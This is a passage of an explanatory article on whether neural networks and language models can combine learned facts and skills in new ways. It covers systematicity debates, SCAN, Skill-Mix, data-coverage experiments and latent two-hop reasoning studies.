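# From patterns to understanding: can learning systems combine what they find in data?

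## What is the difference between finding a pattern and understanding it?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. These programs, including the language models behind chatbots, are very good at finding patterns. A pattern is a regularity in data that lets a system predict one part of the data from another. For example, "once upon a" predicts "time", and a falling barometer predicts rain. People have long disagreed about whether a program that finds enough patterns also comes to understand anything, and much of the dispute is about whether the program can combine the patterns it has found.

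Suppose a system has stored two sentences, "Lena is a citizen of Japan" and "The head of state of Japan is Naruhito". It can answer a question about Lena's nationality or Japan's head of state by looking up the right sentence. But neither sentence alone answers the question "Who is the head of state of Lena's country?" The system has to use the first fact to get from Lena to Japan and the second to get from Japan to Naruhito, although the question never mentions Japan. Experimenters have asked language models many questions of this form, because having both facts does not guarantee that a model can answer.

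Now suppose the facts are the same, but nobody asks a question that connects them. Lena wants help with a letter accepting an invitation from Naruhito, and she doesn't mention her citizenship. A good secretary who knew both facts would realise that she is writing to her own head of state and might suggest a different form of address.

Answering the joint question takes composition but not abstraction. Composition means joining learned parts (facts, skills or concepts) so that the whole does something no part does alone. An abstraction is a concept or rule that drops the details of its examples and so applies to cases unlike them. A system that had read about thousands of citizens and their governments might arrive at the rule that a person's head of state is whoever heads the person's country of citizenship, even if no text stated it. It could then apply the rule to a country founded last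 week.

*Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) uses the concept "bridge" to show how widely people apply abstractions. An image classifier can correctly label a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. People also apply the concept to the bridge of a nose, a bridge loan and bridging the gender gap, and they can say what is on each side of that gap. Mitchell describes abstraction as extending a concept to new situations by mapping the essence of one situation onto another. Her judgment that no AI system came close to this is five years old and predates current models, but her description of the ability is still useful.

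"Understanding" is harder to define, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it has no rigorous definition that everyone accepts. Philosophers do agree on a rough contrast with knowledge, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021). A person can look outside and know that it is raining, yet know almost nothing about why it rains or when it will stop. To understand even a small event, such as a coffee cup spilling, the person connects it with something else, such as a knee that jostled the table. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) build on this idea in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* and separate three tiers of understanding: having a concept that unites different descriptions of one thing, connecting concepts into facts about the world, and grasping a principle that unites many facts.

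The practical notion for judging machines is usable understanding, which is knowledge that its holder can apply to new questions and situations. This definition leaves out the feeling of insight, which the philosopher Henk de Regt has argued is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. It does matter who applies the knowledge, because a sailor can plan a voyage with a tide table that understands nothing, and a program might reliably apply a rule that no person can follow.

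So there are three abilities here, and people often run them together:

- combining given parts on demand, as in the question about Lena's head of state;
- extracting a concept or law that nobody stated, as with the general rule about citizens;
- noticing, unasked, what is worth combining, as with the letter.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Noticing is difficult in a way that answering the joint question is not, because a system with a million stored facts has about 500 billion pairs to choose from, and nearly all of them are pointless. Researchers who describe combination as the threshold of general intelligence could mean any of the three.

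### How current systems learn

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units and the connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and the model stores what it learns in these weights. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this process involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computation.

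A network learns which features to detect from its training data, and nobody programs them in. In an image model, early layers may respond to edges, and deeper layers may combine those edges into faces. Networks do combine features in this sense, but the dispute is about combinations that are absent from the training data, and the combination of edges into faces is common there.

Developers then refine the model. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, selected set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model tries answers and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that receive a reward. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In Lena's case, the model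 might first write that she is a citizen of Japan. "Japan" is then part of the text in front of the model, and the remaining question is about a single fact.

None of this determines how a model arrives at its predictions. On a deflationary view, it tallies which words tend to follow which, on an enormous scale, and has no grasp of what the words are about. The extreme case is "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. It passes for intelligent by looking up every input in a vast table of matching outputs. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the training objective reveals little about the model's method, and that one model may rely on memorised fragments for some tasks and on something closer to a principle for others. If they are right, a good answer does not by itself show which method produced it, and a tester has to find questions on which a lookup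 table would fail.

### Why no store can hold every combination

Such questions exist because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. There are $\binom{100}{4}$ = 3,921,225 ways to choose four skills from 100. A system that stored 100,000 examples, each showing one group of four, would cover under 3% of these groups. If it could only repeat what it had stored, it would fail on the rest.

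That figure is small compared with a modern training set, though. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) estimates that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, holds up to 50 billion sentences. That is enough to include examples of all four million groups many times over. The number of groups has to be larger before it proves anything about a large language model, but it grows quickly. Choosing groups of five from 1,000 skills gives more than eight trillion groups. Even if each of the 50 billion sentences illustrated a different group, the collection would cover less than 1% of them.

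*Skill-Mix* turns this arithmetic into a test. The tester picks a few skills and a topic at random and asks for a short text that shows all the skills at once, such as two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring and a *modus ponens* (the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"). To estimate how often a given combination already occurs in the training text, Yu and colleagues multiply frequencies. If a typical skill appears in a share $p_s$ of sentences, a typical topic in a share $p_t$, and there are $L$ sentences, then a particular set of $k$ skills on a particular topic should occur about

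$$p_s^k \, p_t \, L$$

times. After dropping the commonest skills they put $p_s$ at no more than 0.0144 and $p_t$ at no more than 0.0022. For four skills the formula then gives up to about five occurrences, so a big enough memory might get by. With five skills it gives at most 0.07, and with six at most 0.001. Most combinations of that size should never have occurred at all.

GPT-4, the strongest model Yu and colleagues tried in 2023, earned full marks on about 12% of the groups of five skills in the strictest version of the test. Even if it had memorised every group of five in its training text, that would account for roughly 7 of those 12 percentage points, and the rest would have to be new combinations. The calculation assumes that skills turn up independently of one another, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. It also uses a public collection of text in place of GPT-4's own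 training text, which outsiders cannot inspect. Either point could matter for five skills, where the margin is small. The margin is much larger for six skills, where GPT-4 earned full marks on about 8% of groups and, under the same assumptions, memorisation could account for at most 0.1 percentage points.

### How to build a fair test

Counting shows that new combinations must exist. To test what a system does with them, an experimenter needs to know which ones are new, and the surest way is to control the training data. *Complexity Induction* (2026) does this with images of a circle, a rectangle or a triangle in red, blue, green or yellow, which makes twelve combinations. Two of them, the red circle and the yellow triangle, never appear in training. The training images still include red rectangles, red triangles and circles in the three other colours, so the network has been trained on every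 shape and every colour. If the network then names a red circle correctly, it cannot be recalling an earlier red circle. A second version of the experiment withholds the green circle and the blue triangle instead, to check that the result does not depend on one particular choice of combinations.

The experimenter leaves the red circle out of the training data to test the system on it later. This makes it a held-out combination, and success on such combinations is called compositional generalisation.

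Most machine-learning tests are less demanding. A distribution is the process that generates the examples, together with how often it produces each kind. An in-distribution test draws new examples from the same process as the training data, such as a new picture of a slightly larger blue circle. An out-of-distribution test uses examples of a kind that the training process did not produce. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) arranges the possibilities in levels. At the lowest level, training has covered every value and every combination. At the middle levels, it has covered every value but not every combination, as with the red circle. At the highest level, the test contains values that training never included, such as a purple hexagon. Some researchers count the middle levels as out-of-distribution, while others treat them as a separate category.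 The highest level tests something other than composition, so a system that fails on purple hexagons may still be good at recombining what it has learned.

Withholding a combination is not enough if the system can get the answer another way. Suppose that a web page in the training data names Lena's head of state. The system can then answer the joint question with a single lookup. Such leaks are likely for famous people, but experimenters can avoid them by inventing the people. Or suppose that everyone in the test is Japanese. A system could ignore the names and answer "Naruhito" every time. That would be a shortcut, a feature that gives the right answer in the data without the intended reasoning. Experimenters can prevent it by varying the citizenships until ignoring the name stops working.

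The word "held-out" also needs care when a model has already been trained on much of the web. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) fine-tunes a language model on texts that combine one to three skills, then tests it on combinations of four and five, and on skills that were left out of the fine-tuning. Those skills were hardly new to the model, because its pre-training text must have contained many examples of skills such as metaphor.

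Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found a leak that is much easier to miss. They trained small networks to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters, and tested them on sequences absent from training. One sequence might keep only the vowels, take the most frequent letter and then sort. Another might apply the same operations but keep only the vowels at the end. Both turn "banana" into "a", but they differ on "rabbit", where the most frequent letter is "b" and the second sequence leaves nothing. The two sequences agree whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel, so a network trained on one has in effect seen many of the other's answers.

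To measure how much this matters, Pruthi and colleagues grouped sequences that gave the same output on at least 1% of random inputs, and put each group entirely in training or entirely in the test. Networks trained only on final answers got 4% right. The same kind of network got 70% when every group in the test also had members in training. It got 84% on a split with nominally no overlap, where sequences counted as equivalent only if they agreed on 95% of inputs. All three scores are for "unseen combinations". They conclude that a combination should count as unseen only if it maps inputs to outputs in a new way, which seems right. Networks also trained on the intermediate results did far better, at least on sequences of the length they were trained on.

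A test can also be unfair to the learner. In the same experiments, accuracy fell as operations appeared in positions where they had rarely appeared in training. A network trained only on examples where "sort" is the last step may fail when it comes first, but that failure is weak evidence about whether the network can combine operations in general. The two problems are hard to separate completely, because a split that removes overlap can change which operations appear in which positions.

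Testing whether a system has grasped an abstraction differs from testing whether it can combine parts on demand, because the tester wants to know whether the system has the concept and not merely some good answers about it. For people, a few exam questions are usually enough. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of the countless possible ways, and examiners write questions that catch those misunderstandings. A language model may go wrong in ways that no student does, so its answers to the same few questions are weaker evidence that it understands. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) proposes testing each concept through many varied instances, including some unlike anything in the training set.

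Neither method tests the third ability, noticing. A request for two sentences with a metaphor and a red herring already names the parts to combine, and the question about Lena's head of state more or less does too. To test noticing, the experimenter would have to bury the two facts among thousands of others, ask for something else, such as help with a letter, and see whether the system mentions the connection. The results would be hard to score because there is no complete list of connections worth making, and a system that mentioned every connection it could find would include the right one among many that were not worth making.

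## Do neural networks combine learned parts in ways they were never shown?

Philosophers argued about this question long before anyone could train a large network. In the 1980s, researchers who called themselves connectionists proposed neural networks as models of the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks were the wrong kind of system to explain how people think. Experimenters later built tests of compositional generalisation around their argument.

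### The systematicity argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn started from the observation that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and nobody has to learn the two thoughts separately. This property is called systematicity.

A mind that works with symbols would have this property automatically. Suppose that a thought, like a sentence, has parts, and that its content depends on those parts and their arrangement. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* points out that the content of "Mary loves John" depends on the content of "loves" but not on the content of "neighbor". A mind that has the parts "John", "Mary" and "loves", and a procedure for putting names into the two places, can form both "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary". Building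 a mind that could form only one of these thoughts would take extra work.

Nothing about a neural network guarantees that if it can represent "John loves Mary", it can also represent "Mary loves John". An engineer could use a separate unit for each and remove either without disturbing the other. A network might represent both, but only because somebody wired or trained it that way. If the mind were such a network, the systematicity of human thought would look like luck.

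A connectionist could respond by building a network that contains symbols with parts and rules for rearranging them. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that such a network implements a symbol system, much as transistors implement a computer program, and that the explanation still lies in the symbols. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they fail as a theory of the mind, but if they explain it by implementing a "language of thought" (an inner system of sentence-like symbols), they offer no alternative to the language-of-thought theory.

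Some critics replied that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. Paul Smolensky instead tried to show that a network could represent structure without containing symbols in the ordinary sense. In his 1990 scheme, a vector (a list of numbers, here the activity of a group of units) stands for each person, and another vector stands for each role in the sentence. An operation written $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which ties a person to a role. Adding the results gives a single pattern for the whole thought. Leaving out the verb, which works the same way, we have:

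$$\text{John loves Mary} \;=\; \mathbf{j}\otimes\mathbf{r}_{\text{lover}} \;+\; \mathbf{m}\otimes\mathbf{r}_{\text{loved}}$$

Swapping $\mathbf{j}$ and $\mathbf{m}$ gives "Mary loves John". If the two role vectors have length one and are at right angles, multiplying the pattern by $\mathbf{r}_{\text{lover}}$ cancels the second term and returns $\mathbf{j}$. The network can therefore recover who loves whom, even though no separate group of units holds the symbol "John".

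Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that "John" is not really present in the summed pattern and so cannot cause anything. They also thought Smolensky had shown only that a network can be systematic, when the task was to explain why minds have to be. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several other models offered as answers by then, and judges that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

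This dispute is about what a network's design guarantees. Even without such a guarantee, a trained network could recombine what it has learned, and experimenters can test whether it does.

### A test with the word "jump"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested this with a miniature language called SCAN. A network reads a command and writes out the matching actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. "And" and "after" join two commands. The language has only 13 words and 6 actions, but the words form 20,910 commands.

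Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were the standard design for machine translation at the time. They tried 180 versions of these networks and withheld different sets of commands from training.

| Commands withheld from training | Best accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions (the longest in training needed 22) | 20.8% |
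| Every longer command built from "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every longer command built from "jump" | 1.2% |

The high score on the random fifth did not depend on the large training set. A network trained on just 4% of the commands still got about 93% of the others right. But these test commands were mostly new pairings of familiar halves. For example, a network might have to carry out "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" after training on many commands that contained one half or the other.

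The "jump" test is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's thought experiment. Training included the bare command "jump" many times, along with commands using other verbs, such as "run", "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". A person who learned these commands would have no trouble with "jump twice", but the networks almost always failed.

The contrast with "turn left" suggests why. Although training never included "turn left twice", the action LTURN occurred in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left and jump left", so the networks could learn directly from examples how LTURN fits into longer sequences. In training for the "jump" test, JUMP occurred only as the answer to the command "jump" on its own. Lake and Baroni compared the network's internal representations of the verbs, on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. "Run" scored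 0.73 with "look", but "jump" scored only 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. The network had not learned to treat "jump" as the same kind of verb as the others.

The test was arguably unfair, since nothing in the training data showed that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. Lake and Baroni therefore added some longer commands with "jump" to the training data. With 8 of these commands, the network's accuracy on the rest was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. The network did generalise, but it needed many examples to learn something that a person would infer from one. Its mistakes were also strange. After the "turn left" training, it could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

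Other researchers soon varied the test. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) used only words that had already appeared in longer commands in the network's training, so that just their arrangement was new, and its results supported Lake and Baroni's conclusion. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), however, found some generalisation in well-tuned models with attention, a mechanism that lets a network give different weight to different input words at each step. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes what these networks do as "fuzzy, similarity-based" generalisation, which seems a fair summary of the results on recurrent networks.

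Today's language models use a newer design, the transformer, which relies heavily on attention. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) trained transformers on SCAN with extra verbs added, to see whether more examples of how verbs behave would help with "jump". The extra verbs helped only when each of them appeared in several longer commands. In one version, a tenth of the extra verbs had 500 longer commands each but most had only one, and the transformer failed to generalise.

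### Practice on changing languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used a small standard transformer but changed what it was trained on. In each of 100,000 training episodes, the network receives a few worked examples from a made-up language and then a new instruction in the same language. The next episode uses another language in which the same words have different meanings, so memorising that "dax" means red doesn't help. To do well, the network has to work out the meanings from the examples and then combine them.

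Lake and Baroni call this meta-learning for compositionality, where "meta-learning" means learning how to learn. They compared the trained network with 25 people on a language new to both. In one version, "dax" stands for a red circle and "lug" for a blue one. "Fep" repeats the word before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. After 14 such examples, each person had to produce the circles for 10 new instructions.

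People gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time. For answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The network's answers were sampled at random according to the probabilities it assigned them. When it always gave its most probable answer, it made no mistakes. However, all of the network's results come from the most systematic of ten training runs.

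The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as treating every word as the name of one colour. This similarity is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such mistakes in the training answers at about the human rate.

They then returned to SCAN, where they swapped the meanings of words from one practice episode to the next. A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of the "jump" commands wrong. Meta-learning reduced the error rate to 0.22%, but the model still failed on every command that needed a longer action sequence than any in training.

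One can object that the network has already practised exactly what the "jump" test measures, because it has spent thousands of episodes combining new words after seeing each one alone. Lake and Baroni accept much of this. They say that the method works when a new episode resembles the practice episodes, even if its instructions are new, but that it will not help a standard network generalise beyond that range. The failure on long commands fits this description. In defence of the method, they point out that children get better at learning words as they grow, and that people need years of schooling to become systematic in mathematics or programming.

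The objection limits what the experiment shows about ordinary training on text, where nobody arranges the practice. But this standard network was plainly systematic within its range, which contradicts the view that such networks cannot be systematic at all. The stricter point about guarantees still holds, since Lake and Baroni themselves say that the systematicity comes from the training data and is not built into the network's design. When they trained the same design only to copy answers from the examples, it predicted people's responses far worse.

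### What the training data have to cover

If the data make the difference, the natural next step is to find out which data are enough without specially designed practice. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied this with tasks made from a fixed stock of parts, which they call modules. Each task combines a few modules, and each module in it has a strength between 0.5 and 1. With 16 modules there are 560 possible groups of three, even before the strengths vary. In their main family of tasks, the correct output for an input $x$ is

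$$f_z(x) = \Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k z_k\,\Theta_k\,x\Big)$$

Here $\Theta_k$ is a table of numbers that defines module $k$, and $z_k$ is the module's strength, which is zero if the task does not use the module. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\Omega$ turns the result into the output. The network under test receives $x$ and some description of the task, but never the tables. Redhardt and colleagues trained standard networks on some of the tasks and tested them on the others.

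Performance on the held-out tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew, and the number that a network needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. Larger networks also did better, even though they have more room to memorise their training tasks instead of finding what the tasks share. In one set of experiments, with 16 modules and groups of three, predictions accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct answers. This held whether the description named the modules directly, put them into a sentence or only gave examples of the task. When a network succeeded, Redhardt and colleagues could also identify the modules a task used from the network's internal activity.

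They also proved that a network can handle every task in such a family with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising every task takes a number that grows exponentially. The proof shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it. The paper was first titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, and the change to "can lead" is sensible because some training sets did not lead to generalization.

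Suppose four modules A, B, C and D have the hidden numbers 2, 3, 4 and 1, and the output is the absolute value of their weighted sum. Training includes A with B, and C with D, each with several different weights. A learner can work out that A and B are either 2 and 3 or −2 and −3, since both give the same outputs. Likewise, C and D are either 4 and 1 or −4 and −1. But the learner can't tell whether B and C have the same sign, so it doesn't know whether combining them with both weights set to 1 gives 7 or 1. Adding A with C to the training data shows that the signs match, because the output with those weights is 6 and would be 2 if the signs differed. The learner then has enough information to work out every pair.

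A training set that pairs A with B, A with C, and B with C also has three pairs, but it leaves out D, so no learner could predict what D does. In experiments, Redhardt and colleagues found that networks did badly when a module never appeared in training, and also when the modules fell into groups that never mixed. Networks also did worse when a few modules appeared only rarely, but not when a few were especially common.

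Experiments with images and robots also suggest that variety in the training data helps. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of data separately from the number of concepts and combinations in it, and concluded that diversity drives compositional generalisation, "not mere data scale". In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned to carry out commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, training in each test on a third of the possible commands. With 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, it succeeded on 85.1% of the commands it had not learned, but with 4, 4 and 3, only 29%. The smaller vocabulary also cut the number of training commands from 60 to 16, so the lower success rate could be due to less variety, less data or both.

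In Redhardt and colleagues' tasks, every module combines with the others by the same rule, but real concepts interact in more particular ways. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) discusses a system that has to draw a peacock eating rice when its training images show peacocks and rice only separately. These images don't show how a beak picks up rice. The system could learn that from a picture of a chicken eating rice, and take the colourful tail from the pictures of peacocks. Kong and colleagues prove that a system can produce a new combination if each of the smaller interactions it needs appears in some training example, not necessarily the same one. Practising the parts alone may not be enough in other settings either. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning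 on single skills did not reliably carry over to tasks that combine them.

### When nearly complete data are not enough

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied tasks whose parts share no common rule. They defined "pattern matching" narrowly, as replacing one piece of an input with another that has behaved identically so far.

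For example, suppose a system learns from these three statements:

- The river through the capital of France is the Seine.
- The river through the home of the Louvre is the Seine.
- The metro in the capital of France opened in 1900.

In the training data, "the capital of France" and "the home of the Louvre" have given the same answer in the same context. If the system treats them as interchangeable, it can go from the fact that the metro in the capital of France opened in 1900 to the inference that the metro in the home of the Louvre opened in 1900. Chang and colleagues say that such a question lies within the coverage of the training data, because a chain of substitutions connects it to something in the data. If the data didn't show the two descriptions giving the same answer, there would be no evidence that they are interchangeable, and the question would lie outside the coverage.

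One match is weak evidence, however, since the Seine also runs through Rouen. Chang and colleagues therefore count the number $k$ of shared contexts in which two pieces have produced the same answer, provided they have never produced different ones.

Their experiments used 50 meaningless tokens in place of cities and rivers. Each input has three tokens, and the answer is

$$t = f_2\big(f_1(x_1, x_2),\, x_3\big)$$

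In the example, $f_1$ turns "capital" and "France" into Paris, which the input never mentions, and $f_2$ turns Paris and "river" into the Seine. Chang and colleagues chose both functions' outputs at random so that a network could not exploit any other regularity. They then trained GPT-2, a small 2019 transformer design, from scratch on some of the inputs.

With 5,000 training examples, every test question that used only familiar steps was within coverage at $k=1$, so a perfect substituter could have answered them all. The real network needed stronger evidence and reached near-perfect accuracy only at around 20,000 examples, out of about 61,000 possible combinations of familiar steps. In a run with 10,000 examples, the network became accurate much sooner on questions with higher values of $k$, but its accuracy on questions outside the coverage stayed at the level of guessing however long it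 trained.

Chang and colleagues also proved that the data a learner of this kind needs grows roughly as $n^c$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $c = 2.5 - 0.5/k$. They measured an exponent of 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens requires almost five times as much data. The exponent stayed about the same when they made the network about twenty times larger, from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

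The difference between the tasks probably explains why Redhardt and colleagues' larger networks did better. Their modules always combine in the same way, so a network that finds the rule can apply it to thousands of new groups. A random table has no rule to find, so the network has to learn each entry from the data. Ordinary language lies in between. Chang and colleagues note that a network could go beyond their limit by exploiting other regularities, for example by using the same operation at both steps. Their limit therefore applies to one way of generalising, not to neural networks in general.

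They also found a kind of task on which the network struggled even with almost all the data. For example, a shop might work out a delivery zone from the warehouse and the customer, then set a price from the zone and the item. Warehouse-customer pairs in the same zone are interchangeable, and a learner can discover this from the prices. But if each customer also has a personal discount, the customer affects the price through both the zone and the discount. Two customers in the same zone no longer pay the same price for the same item, so a learner that relies on substitution has no reason to group them together based on the prices.

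In the experimental version of this task, GPT-2 trained on 50,000 examples failed to master the remaining combinations, under conditions that had been ample for the simpler task. A version with 1.5 billion parameters did little better. After extremely long training, the smaller network reached 96% accuracy. In terms of the example, though, its internal activity showed a separate representation of the zone for each customer rather than a single shared one. It had learned to give good answers without forming the concept that would have made the task simple. Training the network to write out the intermediate step helped but did not remove the problem.

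All of these experiments depend on control over the training data, but a language model's pre-training text may already contain the held-out combinations. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) proposes a test for such models that doesn't hold out any combinations. The model is given all 16 examples of a puzzle in which each letter of a four-letter string controls four squares of a grid, and it has to write a program that reproduces the grids. A program that uses this structure needs one short rule for each value of each letter and has a size of 40 on the paper's measure, compared with 320 for a program that simply lists all 16 grids.

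When each letter controlled one row of the grid, programs by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, had an average size of about 47. When each letter controlled four scattered squares, the average was 318. The programs were almost free of errors in both cases, but with the scattered squares o3-mini had practically copied out the examples. So o3-mini could get every example right whether it had found the rule, as with the rows, or missed the same kind of rule, as with the scattered squares. Newer models may do better.

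## Can a language model combine two facts it has stored?

The networks in Chang and colleagues' experiments had to find a middle item that the input never mentioned, but they were trained on thousands of worked combinations. Language models mostly learn facts one at a time, from separate documents, and have to combine them to answer a question. "Who is the head of state of Lena's country?" is a two-hop question, which means that answering it requires two facts, and the first supplies the subject of the second. If Lena's country is Japan, then Japan is the bridge, the unstated middle item that links the two facts.

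Models do much better on such questions when they can write a chain of thought first. If they have to answer immediately, they must find Japan and use it internally. The results below are all for answers given without a chain of thought.

### The compositionality gap

A model can fail a two-hop question because it doesn't know one of the facts. In 2023, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap, a measure that rules out this explanation. They asked about each fact separately, kept the two-hop questions for which the model knew both facts, and calculated the share of those it still got wrong. If a model knows both facts behind 100 questions but gets 40 of those questions wrong, its gap is 40%. They found a large gap in several models, including one with 175 billion parameters.

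But a small gap would not prove that a model combines facts, because it may be using a shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The United States hosted them that year, 1984. Johansson is American, and many web pages mention her together with the United States, so a model could get this right without using the year. It could also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries. Yang and colleagues found that 85% of the questions in one earlier two-hop collection were open to shortcuts.

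Yang and colleagues built a stricter collection from about 100,000 candidate questions. They searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections as a substitute for the models' own training text, and discarded a question if its first item and its answer ever appeared in the same document. When scoring a model, they also left out questions whose answers it might have guessed without the first item, and rejected answers in which it wrote out the bridge.

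They tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232 questions. When the bridge was a country, the best models correctly answered over 80% of the questions for which they knew both facts. One such question asks for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is located. When the bridge was a year, the figure was about 6%. Larger models did slightly better than smaller ones.

Models can join some stored facts without an obvious shortcut, but their success depends heavily on the type of question. Because the filtering left 6,975 questions with a year as the bridge and only 166 with a country, a single average over the whole collection would have made the best models look almost incapable of joining facts. A collection of mostly country questions would have made them look good at it.

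### Teaching a model invented facts

Searching public text can't rule out every shortcut, since a model may have learned from documents that the search missed. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on 693 pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with each question and answer worded 30 different ways.

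For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a joint question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer, so the models had plenty of practice at answering two-hop questions. For the other 243 pairs, the models saw only the separate facts, and Balesni and colleagues tested them on the joint questions about these pairs.

The models could recall the separate facts and did well when they wrote out the steps. But when they had to answer immediately, all four scored no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues could measure the probabilities of two of the models, and both gave the correct city about the same probability as a city picked at random from the other answers. An earlier version of the paper called this failure the "two-hop curse", and people still use the name.

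The curse has an important exception. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on facts that connect an invented person to something real, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked questions that also required a fact the model might have learned in pre-training, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. Across 17 sets of about 20 facts each, the model recalled over 99% of the new facts. It answered about 65% of the questions correctly when they named the real thing directly, and about 20% of the two-hop questions, which named only the invented person. That 20% is modest, but the model could not have memorised the answers, because the people were invented.

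Llama 3 8B could also combine two invented facts if they appeared in the same training document, or if both were in the prompt. Success with a shared document is less impressive, because Russ and Showing appear close together and the model can learn a direct association between them. When Balesni and colleagues put facts about ten other couples between the two facts, accuracy fell to chance.

They did not explain why one familiar fact makes such a difference. In preliminary experiments, the learning rate, the amount of repetition and the number of different wordings did not account for it. To find the cause, researchers have had to look at what happens inside the network.

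### From one layer to the next

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B. For each token it keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that every layer updates, partly by drawing on the states of earlier tokens. While the model works out the next token, information moves only up the stack. For the question about Lena, this suggests two steps:

1. The lower layers combine "Lena" with "country", so that the hidden state at the end of that phrase comes to represent Japan.
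2. The higher layers combine this state with "head of state" and retrieve Naruhito.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question that leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin. According to Balesni and colleagues, Lindsey's team found both two-step circuits (connected groups of internal components) and shortcut circuits, which here would lead straight from Dallas to Austin. A model can therefore have both routes, and we can't tell from a correct answer how much each contributed.

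In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on meaningless symbols and followed the two steps inside it. The training data contained every separate fact, but two-hop examples for only some of them. The hidden state contained strong evidence of the bridge by the fifth layer, and the probability of the final answer began to rise after that.

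The network could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already served as a second step in some training example, even if the first fact had not appeared in any two-hop example. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, the network failed no matter how long Zhang and colleagues trained it.

Suppose the network gets the simple question "Who is the head of state of Japan?" The lower layers can use the word "Japan" to retrieve Naruhito, so by the fifth layer only a simple conversion from the hidden state to the output remains. Zhang and colleagues checked this by fitting a linear formula to that conversion, and the fit was nearly perfect. In the two-hop question, Japan appears only as a hidden state at the fifth layer, after the lower layers that can retrieve Naruhito. The upper layers would have to retrieve Naruhito themselves, and training on the simple question doesn't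 teach them to do that.

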